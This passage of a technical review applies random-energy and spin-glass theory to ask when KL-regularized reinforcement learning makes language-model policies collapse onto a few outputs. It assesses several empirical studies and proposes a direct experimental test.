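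| λ = 0.04: two samples are identical | 0.24 | 0.43 |

In the limit of large trees, the sharing probabilities are 1 − λ/λ₁ for openings and 1 − λ/λ₂ for texts in the first example, and 1 − λ/λ₀ for both in the second. The joint law of all the shares is a nested version of the Poisson–Dirichlet law. It is one of Ruelle's cascades, which later became the standard limiting objects for systems with this kind of hierarchy, according to *Michel Talagrand and the Rigorous Theory of Mean Field Spin Glasses* (2026).

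In the first example at λ = 0.08, about half of all pairs of samples share an opening, yet the policy has some 10²² typical continuations for each opening. The participation ratio over exact strings is therefore practically zero and does not detect the condensation. If "opening" stands for a theme, an argument or a plot, the policy concentrates on a few themes and keeps rewording them. Detecting this requires grouping the samples and calculating the participation ratio over the groups. In the second example, grouping adds little because samples that share a theme are almost always the same text.

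A tree with k levels has at most k transitions, and fewer if a lower level would freeze before a higher one. As the number of levels goes to infinity, Derrida expects a range of temperatures in which transitions occur continuously. A language model generates text from left to right, so its possible texts form a tree with one level per word. Whether its policy would freeze from the first word onwards depends on how early in the text the reward is decided.

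One can choose the sizes and variances of the tree's levels to reproduce the pair correlations of other models exactly, as Derrida does for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick spin glass. The tree then has the same average of Z at every temperature as the original model, and the same average of the product of Z at any two temperatures. Derrida sees no reason for averages of products of three Z's to agree. A tree fitted to the measured pair correlations of a reward model would also be an approximation, and it might predict the wrong freezing points.

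### When correlated rewards behave like independent ones

Positive correlation within a tree does not always lower the maximum reward. Kistler (2014), in *Derrida's random energy models*, shows that the branches can be arranged so that the best leaves still reach the level for independent energies. This happens in the second example in the table but not in the first, where counting by total reward alone gives a best reward of 14.1, but no opening is good enough for any text to reach it.

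The borderline case is a tree whose levels all have the same freezing point. *A generalized model interpolating between the random energy model and the branching random walk* (2021) reports that the highest values match those of independent energies if the tree has a fixed number of equal levels. If the number of levels grows with the size of the system, only a logarithmic correction to the maximum changes. Kistler places this class of models, which includes many that are not trees, at the edge of what the random energy model describes. Models with stronger correlations fall outside it.

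The rewards of different outputs can also be nearly independent if the reward depends on interactions among many parts of a text. Derrida and Mottishaw recall that the random energy model is the large-p limit of spin models in which each energy term involves p spins. Two configurations with overlap q, the average product of their corresponding spins, have energies with a correlation of qᵖ. If they agree on 90 per cent of their spins, q is 0.8, and the correlation is 0.64 for p = 2, 0.11 for p = 10 and 0.001 for p = 30.

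The opposite extreme is a reward that sums separate contributions from each part of the text. For example, a text might have 1,000 positions with two equally likely choices at each, where the choice at position i adds either hᵢ or −hᵢ to the reward, and the hᵢ are fixed draws from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The reward has a standard deviation of about 32, so the formula for independent rewards gives λ_c = 0.85. But the tilted policy makes each choice independently and never freezes. Its entropy is still about 65 nats at λ = 0.1, because both choices keep substantial probability where hᵢ is close to zero, and it grows in proportion to the number of positions. The participation ratio is the product of the ratios for the single positions, so it shrinks exponentially with length.

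In the tree, unlike in this example, the score of a continuation depends on the opening. Merhav makes the same distinction for codes that describe a signal in two parts. If the second part uses the same list of codewords whatever the first part is, the code amounts to two independent codes. Similarly, if the score of a continuation were the same after every opening, the opening would freeze at λ₁ and the continuation at λ₂, in an order that depends on those values.

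A small random sample of configurations from a correlated model behaves much more like the random energy model than the whole model does. In *A New REM Conjecture*, Ben Arous, Gayrard and Kuptsov consider Gaussian energies on N two-valued spins, where the correlation between two energies increases with the overlap of their configurations and is zero when the configurations agree on exactly half of their spins. They sample each configuration with the same small probability. If the sample is small enough, its highest energies form the same Poisson process as independent energies would, and its Boltzmann weights follow the Poisson–Dirichlet law below the usual freezing point. The logarithm of the sample size must grow more slowly than √N for energies that are sums of separate contributions from each spin, and more slowly than N for pairwise interactions. They prove that the Poisson process fails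 in both cases when the logarithm grows at the limiting rate (√N or N). Whether the process also fails with interactions of three or more spins is not known.

For the additive case, Concetti and Franchini prove the same limit even for exponentially large samples, of order e^(cN) for small enough c. They allow uneven base probabilities and keep each configuration with a probability proportional to its base probability, so the sample is essentially a set of draws from the base policy. The full proof is in a companion preprint, *REM universality for linear random energy* (2026).

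This is consistent with the breakdown at √N, because Ben Arous and his co-authors shift the energies by a fixed amount before comparing them with a Poisson process, whereas Concetti and Franchini shift them by an amount that depends on the particular hᵢ. A shift shared by all outputs cancels when the policy is normalized, so Concetti and Franchini's newer result is the relevant one for reweighted samples. It determines the form of the statistics, but the freezing point still depends on the rewards. As with independent rewards, the sample freezes when the KL divergence of the tilted policy from the base policy equals the logarithm of the sample size, but the formula for the KL divergence is different.

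In the example with 1,000 positions, a sample of 1,000 outputs freezes at λ = 8.5. A sample of 2⁵⁰⁰ outputs would freeze at about λ = 0.63, whereas the formula for independent Gaussian rewards gives 1.2. With additive rewards, even a sample this large can freeze, although the policy itself does not freeze at any positive λ.

An older form of universality concerns typical energies, not the best outputs. Mertens and Bauke conjectured that in a very small window around a typical energy, the energies of many correlated models look like independent random points. Bovier and Kurkova proved this for a broad class of models in *Local energy statistics in disordered systems*. Condensation depends on the extremes, where correlations do matter, so the result has no direct implication for a policy at low λ.

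### Freezing in a random grammar

A freezing transition also occurs in a statistical model of language that has no reward. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (De Giuli, 2026) analyzes an ensemble of random grammars. Each grammar has N hidden symbols, such as "sentence" or "noun phrase", and rules that replace a hidden symbol with either two hidden symbols or a word. Each rule has a random weight whose logarithm is Gaussian with variance 1/(2ε), and the weight of a sentence's derivation is the product of the weights of the rules it uses. When ε is large, all rules are about equally likely and the output is babble, but a few rules dominate when ε is small.

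The link to the random energy model is the sum over the N² possible replacements of a given symbol. The terms are exponentials of independent Gaussians, so the earlier formula for λ_c applies with M = N², σ² = 1/(2ε) and λ fixed at 1. The sum freezes when σ/√(2 log M) exceeds 1, which happens when

x = ε log N

is below 1/8. De Giuli therefore lets N grow while keeping x fixed, and finds that the use of rules condenses below x = 1/8. The entropy per symbol is of order log N above this point and stays finite below it.

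Giorlandino, De Giuli and Goldt (2026), in *Phase structure of the Random Language Model*, find two earlier thresholds, which correspond to the point 2λ_c where the fluctuations of Z stop being Gaussian. The two symbols produced by the same rule become correlated at x = 1, and single symbols stop being uniformly distributed at x = 1/2. In their simulations with 40 hidden symbols, the number of different rules in a corpus grows roughly as the 0.15 power of its length deep in the frozen phase. The theory predicts an exponent close to 0.5 near the transition. The theory is an approximation rather than a proof, but it also reproduces the simulated energy on both sides of x = 1/8. Because the behaviour depends on log N, the change is smooth in any grammar of practical size, which helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether there was a transition.

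The result is not evidence about reward tilting. The model has no reward or KL penalty, and its "temperature" is the spread of the grammar's rule weights. It would describe a tilted policy only if the reward were a sum of random scores for the rules a text uses. Such a reward would grow with length, which a reward model's score usually does not. The grammar also condenses onto a small set of rules rather than a few texts. A frozen grammar combines these rules in many ways and still has nonzero entropy per symbol, so the number of different texts can keep growing exponentially with length, and a participation ratio over whole texts would go to zero.

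Giorlandino and colleagues also compare the theory with a trained language model, OLMo 2, whose uncertainty about the next token falls slowly as the context gets longer. With two fitted constants, the theoretical curve matches the measurements over most of the range of context lengths. The comparison uses the model's ordinary text predictions, before any optimization for a reward.

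## Experiments on trained language models

A language model that repeats itself after reinforcement learning may have reached a frozen tilted policy, started from a base policy that already repeated itself, or drifted during training to a policy far from the optimum. Telling these cases apart requires the value of λ, the base probabilities and the spread of the rewards. Six studies provide parts of this information, and most of the collapse they report is more likely to have a cause other than freezing.

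### Two correct answers with the same reward

GX-Chen and colleagues calculated the probability ratio of e¹⁰⁰ for λ = 0.001 from the formula for the tilted policy. They checked the formula on simulated policies over 100 tokens, trained for 3,000 gradient steps. At low λ, the simulated policy collapsed onto the token with the highest reward. This is the ordinary low-temperature limit for a fixed set of 100 outputs and involves no transition.

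They tested Qwen2.5-3B, an open language model with about three billion parameters, by asking it for a random integer that is either 1 or 2. The reward was 1 for either number in the required format and 0 for anything else. They trained at λ = 0.001, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.1 with several random seeds. Most runs reached a reward near 1. Of these, all but one of the runs at λ up to 0.03 ended up giving only a single answer, usually 1, which the untrained model also favours.

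Freezing cannot explain this result, because the correct outputs tie, so the optimum has the same share of 1s among them as the base policy. If 99 per cent of the base policy's correct outputs were 1, the optimum would also look collapsed. GX-Chen and colleagues state that 1 is the likelier answer but give no base probabilities, so nobody can calculate how much of the collapse the optimum accounts for. However, most but not all of the collapsed runs settled on 1, so some must have settled on 2. Those runs cannot be close to the optimum, which favours 1 whenever the base policy does, so training caused the collapse in at least those runs.

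The objective does little to prevent collapse onto a single answer, because a policy π falls short of the maximum by only λ KL(π‖p). Suppose that 70 per cent of the base policy's correct outputs give the answer 1 and 30 per cent give 2. A policy that always answers 1 falls short by 0.0004 at λ = 0.001 and by 0.011 at λ = 0.03. A policy that always answers 2 falls short by 0.0012 and 0.036 at the same values of λ. Formatting one answer in a hundred badly lowers the objective by 0.01.

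### How training amplifies a small lead

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the practice of maximizing expected reward. They analyze a policy with one adjustable parameter per answer that follows the exact gradient of the expected reward. Let p_i be the probability of answer i, and let a_i be its reward minus the policy's current average reward. Then

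d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

When two answers are equally good, the one the policy samples more often receives more of the updates, so its probability grows relative to the other's.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that the ratio of two probabilities grows exponentially and that collapse is inevitable, but their equation implies slower growth. For two answers whose rewards differ by Δ, the right-hand side is 2p₁p₂Δ, which shrinks as the second answer disappears, so in the long run the ratio p₁/p₂ grows by 2Δ per unit of training time. If all answers have the same reward, nothing changes. The effect on two correct answers can still be large while the policy is learning to avoid wrong ones. Suppose the correct answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and badly formatted outputs make up the remaining 0.5. By the time the bad outputs have fallen to 1 per cent, the equation has raised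 the ratio of the correct answers' probabilities from 1.5 to about 4.8.

They also state that the equation holds under KL regularization, but their proof differentiates the expected reward alone. With the penalty, each answer's reward gains a term −λ log(p_i/π0_i), and the gradient is zero only at the tilted policy. In the example, once the bad outputs are gone, the penalty pulls the ratio back towards its base value at a rate of 2λp₁p₂. The bad outputs take about 65 units of training time to fall to 1 per cent. Undoing the drift takes about 120 units at λ = 0.03 and about 3,500 at λ = 0.001.

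A run that stops when the reward levels off would therefore look more collapsed at a smaller λ, even though the ratio at the optimum is the same for every λ. A developer could easily mistake this for freezing. The exact gradient can only widen the lead of the answer that is already ahead, so the runs that settled on 2 probably also needed sampling noise. The model is much simpler than a neural network, in which one update changes the probabilities of many answers at once, so the times are only a rough guide.

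Sinha and colleagues isolated the drift well in a grid experiment. An agent moves through a grid to one of two end points with equal rewards, with 35 paths to the first and 7 to the second. They trained it with GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores each sampled answer relative to others in the same group, and added an entropy bonus. If the bonus applies to whole paths, the optimum is uniform over all 42, so the agent should reach the first end point 83 per cent of the time. The trained agent reached it nearly 100 per cent of the time, even though it had found both end points early in training.

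Their remedy divides the reward of each answer by its frequency in the current group of samples. In their model, this makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. They tested the method with the four-billion-parameter model Gemma-3 4B on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with many valid solutions. They measured the share of all valid solutions that appeared in the trained model's samples, averaged over five seeds.

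| Task | GRPO | With rewards divided by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 32% | 90% |
| Boolean expressions | 10% | 61% |

All methods used a KL penalty towards the original model, but the experiments did not vary λ. Every valid solution earned the same reward, so the optimum under the plain penalty keeps the original model's preferences among them. The results do not include a score for the original model, so GRPO's low coverage could come from those preferences, from drift during training or from both, and it is not evidence of freezing.

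### Results of correcting for base probabilities

GX-Chen and colleagues tried to change the optimum with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which adds the bonus that offsets a good answer's lower base probability. The reference output in each batch is the good answer with the highest base probability. On the "1 or 2" task, the model learned in many MARA runs to give the two answers about equally often and still reached a reward near 1.

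The exact optimum under MARA gives every good output the same probability, counting each complete text separately. The task's format requires reasoning before the answer. If the reward depends only on the format and the final number, texts with meaningless reasoning count as good and vastly outnumber sensible ones, so the optimum would consist almost entirely of gibberish. These runs did not encounter this problem. Training starts from an ordinary model and rarely samples such texts, so MARA probably benefits from stopping short of its optimum. Dividing the reward by the frequency of the final answer, as Sinha and colleagues do, avoids the problem.

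In a second experiment, on open-ended questions, GX-Chen and colleagues used one reward model to train Qwen3-1.7B on prompts from real chats and another to score the results. On a separate set of prompts, they counted how many of ten answers to the same prompt were meaningfully different. The average was 4.0 for the untrained model, 3.9 and 4.0 after training with two standard algorithms, and 4.1 and 4.6 with two versions of MARA, each with a standard error of about 0.25. Standard training left this count practically unchanged, even though the reward it optimized rose from 10.9 to about 15. Another measure, based on how similar the answers were in meaning, fell slightly, from 0.22 to 0.19, for both the standard algorithms and MARA.

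The third experiment generated drug-like molecules with REINVENT, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that multiplies the reward by a factor σ before adding it to the base model's log-probability, so σ corresponds to 1/λ. In one task, GX-Chen and colleagues ran REINVENT with σ = 128, 256 and 512, or λ from about 0.008 down to 0.002, with rewards between 0 and 1. Among 10,000 evaluated molecules, REINVENT found about 6,570, 6,620 and 6,750 different ones with a reward above 0.8. MARA found 6,830, 6,750 and 6,790, so its advantage at σ = 128 had nearly disappeared at 512. REINVENT did not generate more repeats as λ fell fourfold. But the counts include molecules from early training, so they are weak evidence of how concentrated the final policy was.

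### Diversity lost before reinforcement learning

Developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers before any reinforcement learning. This supervised fine-tuning involves neither a reward nor λ. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, found that much of the loss of diversity in random-choice tasks happens at this stage. They examined two open model families, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, whose developers published the model after each stage of training. The 15 tasks asked for random choices such as a digit, a die roll or a prime number below 50. For each task, they began the model's answer with each of 100 phrases, from "Just a guess, but:" to more formal ones, and collected 2,000 valid answers per phrase.

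The pretrained models' choices depended strongly on the phrase. A model might favour 7 after one phrase and 1 after another. After supervised fine-tuning, all phrases led to nearly the same distribution, which closely matched one that the pretrained model had already produced for some phrase. Preference training and then reinforcement learning concentrated the probability further on the same favourites, which Samanta and colleagues defined as the options that make up 90 per cent of the matching pretrained distribution. By the end of training, the total probability of these options was about 1.43 times its pretrained value for OLMo 2 and 1.28 times for Tulu 3. It did not rise when the models chose a number between 1 and 500.

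The study describes the process as crystallization, with the matching pretrained distribution as the seed crystal. The temperature does not change in the experiment, and the collapse measured at the fine-tuning stage is mainly a loss of sensitivity to the phrase. A model that gives the same broad distribution after every phrase would count as crystallized by this measure, although no answer dominates. The further concentration in the later stages is compatible with tilting towards a reward. Because the study compared finished models, it cannot separate the effect of λ from that of training.

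Supervised fine-tuning affects the freezing point because the KL penalty in the next stage usually measures the distance from the fine-tuned model, which makes that model, rather than the pretrained one, the base policy. A narrower base policy has a lower entropy H and freezes at a higher λ. Samanta and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Yang and Holtzman that reported that the average number of plausible next tokens falls from about 12 in pretrained models to about 1.2 in fully trained ones. If the logarithm of this number is the entropy per token, a 500-token answer has a base entropy of about 1,240 nats for a pretrained model and 91 for a fully trained one. Under the formula for independent Gaussian rewards, λ_c = σ/√(2H), the freezing point rises from σ/50 to σ/13.5. A developer who uses an already trained model as the base policy for another round of reinforcement learning is closer to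 freezing than one would estimate from the entropy of ordinary English.

### Implementations that optimize something else

All predictions about the tilted policy assume that training maximizes reward minus λ times KL. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that common implementations do not. Training code cannot sum over all possible texts, so it estimates the KL divergence from samples. Let r be the probability of a sampled token under the base policy divided by its probability under the current policy. One estimate, K1, is −log r. The other, K3, is r − 1 − log r, which varies less from sample to sample. Both are correct on average. The code can subtract either estimate from the reward, or add it to the loss and differentiate it directly. Of these four combinations, only K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient on average.

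The others fail in different ways. With K1 in the loss, the gradient of the penalty is zero on average, so λ only adds noise. An experiment that varied λ in such code would compare runs that effectively have no penalty. K3 in the loss, which GRPO made popular, penalizes each token's forward KL divergence, KL(π0‖π), instead of the reverse, KL(π‖π0).

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with all four combinations of K1 or K3 in the reward or the loss, at λ = 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. With K3 in the reward, accuracy collapsed completely or partially at every λ. With K1 in the loss, training was unstable at several values of λ. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable, and K1 in the reward gave higher accuracy. For the Qwen model at λ = 0.05, its average relative advantage was 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on science questions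 outside the training domain. Lower λ generally gave better results. The main experiments did not measure how often a model repeated an answer to the same prompt, so they are evidence about implementation errors and not about freezing.

A forward KL penalty on whole outputs leads to condensation much more easily than the reverse KL penalty that gives the tilted policy. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for the forward penalty, λπ0(y)/(Λ − R(y)), where Λ is a constant slightly above the best reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Moving a share c of the probability onto the best output adds a penalty of only −λ log(1 − c), however rare the output is. For equally likely outputs with independent Gaussian rewards, the best output therefore receives a share of about 1 − λ/r_c, where r_c is the best reward. For e¹⁰⁰ outputs with σ = 1, condensation onto this output starts at λ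 = 14, about 200 times the freezing point of the tilted policy. In GRPO the penalty applies token by token along texts that the current policy samples, so this calculation doesn't carry over directly. The freezing point of the tilted policy doesn't apply there either.

### Reported transitions in preference optimization

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains without a separate reward model, on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In the standard derivation, its optimum is again a tilted policy, for a reward implied by the preferences, and its coefficient β is the same as λ. Pollanen (2026) reports sharp transitions and hysteresis as β varies in *The Viscosity of Logic*. Hysteresis means that the result depends on the earlier values of β used in training as well as the final one.

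The study covers three open models with seven billion parameters each, Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B. Pollanen trained a fresh copy of each model for 200 steps at each of 13 values of β between 0.0005 and 0.1, then tested the copies on 14 short questions about logic, arithmetic, output format, sycophancy and negation. The score for each question compares the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers and is positive if the right answer is more probable.

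For Mistral-7B, the average score on the three logic questions was positive only at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, where it was 0.16, 0.04 and 0.15. It was negative at the other ten values of β, including 0.009, where it was −0.06. The step-to-step fluctuation of the training signal also fell by 37 per cent between β = 0.008 and 0.009. LLaMA-2-7B had no such band of positive logic scores, and all scores for Qwen-1.5-7B changed smoothly. The evidence for a transition is weak even for Mistral-7B. Across five random seeds at β = 0.006, the logic score had a variance of 0.016, or a standard deviation of 0.13. The positive scores are no larger than about one standard deviation, and Pollanen notes that their sign can change with the seed.

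To test for hysteresis, Pollanen trained Mistral-7B in two ways, with five seeds each:

- 200 steps at β = 0.01 gave an average logic score of 0.29.
- 200 steps at β = 0.02, followed by 200 at 0.01, gave −0.12.

A paired t-test gives p = 0.03 for the difference, and a rank test, which makes fewer assumptions, gives p = 0.06. The second group also had twice as much training, and the comparison includes no group with 400 steps at β = 0.01, so the extra steps alone could explain the lower score.

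Pollanen interprets a larger β as stronger optimization pressure, whereas in the standard derivation it is a stronger pull towards the base policy. The measurements fit neither a frozen nor an unfrozen optimum, because training had not come close to one. If people prefer one answer to another nine times out of ten, the two answers' values of log(π/π0) differ at the optimum by 2.2/β, which is about 4,400 nats at β = 0.0005 and 22 at β = 0.1. The preference margins reported for Mistral-7B were 1.4 and 8.3, respectively. If they measure this difference, they are far below the optimum, and they increase with β when they should decrease.

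The optimum is unique at each β, so two runs that reach it must agree. Genuine hysteresis would mean that at least one run had not reached it. A heavy-tailed reward could cause this, because training can stay near the base policy after the optimum has jumped away from it. Detecting this would require data on how often each model repeats its answers, which the study did not collect.

### Tails of two reward models

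Whether a policy condenses suddenly or gradually depends on the upper tail of the rewards. In 2024, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one built on Pythia 1.4B. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens generated by Llama 7B-chat.

They compared the results with Gaussian and exponential distributions on probability plots, where data from the chosen distribution lie on a straight line. They also used the Hill estimator, which estimates the exponent of a power-law tail from the largest values and should stabilize if the tail is heavy. The Pythia model's rewards for random tokens and Starling's rewards for the Llama texts were both approximately Gaussian. The result for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous. Its rewards had a heavier tail than a Gaussian, and one outlier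 on the exponential plot could indicate a heavy-tailed distribution.

Texts from a language model are the relevant case for a KL-regularized policy, so these results favour the gradual, second-order freezing of Gaussian rewards. But they cover only a small part of the tail. The best of 16,000 Gaussian rewards is about four standard deviations above the mean, while with a base entropy of 100 nats the freezing point depends on outputs about 14 standard deviations above the mean. Rewards that high could come from a different kind of output.

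Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for high-reward texts with an algorithm that changes tokens step by step, originally developed to find prompts that bypass a model's safety training. The best text it found had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under the Llama model was −1,340. Producing it one per cent of the time would add 13.4 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean reward by only 0.019 (the paper gives 0.026, which does not match its other figures). This text could dominate the tilted policy only if λ were below 1.9/1,340, or about 0.0014. The real threshold is lower, because ordinary texts with above-average rewards also gain weight as λ falls. The search did not find the exceptional outputs that a first-order jump requires, but it covered only a tiny fraction of the possible texts. Both reward models date from 2024 or earlier, and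 newer ones would need their own measurements.

### What a direct test needs

None of the six papers directly tests whether a policy freezes at the predicted λ. The table lists what each one measured and what it lacks for such a test.

| Study | Values of λ | Quantity measured | Missing for a test of freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GX-Chen and colleagues, "1 or 2" task | 0.001 to 0.1 | Number of times the model gave each answer | Unequal rewards, base probabilities |
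| Sinha and colleagues | One setting | Share of valid solutions found | Several values of λ, results for the original model |
| Samanta and colleagues | None | Distribution over random choices | A known reward and λ |
| Shah and colleagues | 0.05 to 1 | Accuracy | Repeated answers to the same prompt |
| Pollanen | 0.0005 to 0.1 | Scores on 14 questions | Repeated answers, runs close to the optimum |
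| Kwa and colleagues | None | Distribution of rewards | A trained policy, base entropy |

A direct test could begin without any training. It could use prompts that call for a short phrase and have a base entropy H of about 14 nats, so that the base policy typically produces about a million different outputs. A few million samples from the base policy would include most of them. A reward model can score these outputs, and the tilted policy can then be calculated from its formula for any λ. The participation ratio Y of this calculated policy does not depend on how well training works. Comparing Y with the random energy model's prediction would test whether real rewards behave enough like independent ones for the model to apply.

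If the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2, the predicted freezing point σ/√(2H) is 0.038. For equally likely outputs with independent Gaussian rewards, the mean of Y at this size would be about 0.001 at λ = 0.076, 0.16 at λ = 0.038 and 0.54 at λ = 0.019. Real base probabilities are uneven, so the prediction should use the measured probabilities, with random rewards drawn from the fitted distribution.

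The second step is to train a policy on the same prompts at each λ, with the K1 estimate in the reward and the starting model as the base policy. The sampled answers give its mean reward and KL divergence, and from these the value J of the objective. The distance from the tilted policy is then

KL(π‖p) = log Z − J/λ,

where the scored base samples supply Z. A run for which this distance is several nats provides no evidence about freezing, however collapsed it looks. The precision matters at low λ, since an error of 0.01 in J changes the result by half a nat at λ = 0.02.

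One can estimate Y by drawing many answers to each prompt and finding the fraction of pairs that are identical. A hundred answers form 4,950 pairs, so a Y of 0.001 would give about five matches. The number of prompts matters more than the number of answers. At half the freezing point, where Y has a standard deviation of about 0.29 across prompts, 200 prompts would determine the mean to within about 0.02. The analysis should plot each prompt's Y against its own λ/λ_c and group answers with the same meaning.

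Controls can distinguish freezing from the other causes of collapse. Prompts whose correct answers all have the same reward show how much diversity training removes by itself. Comparing runs that approach the same λ from above and from below, with equal numbers of steps, reveals path dependence. The strongest check is how the freezing point scales with entropy. If the spread of rewards is the same, prompts with a base entropy of 56 nats should freeze at half the λ of prompts with 14 nats. There is no reason to expect drift during training to produce this factor of two. At 56 nats there are too many outputs to list in full, so this comparison would rely on trained policies, and the check that training had come close to the optimum would be less direct.
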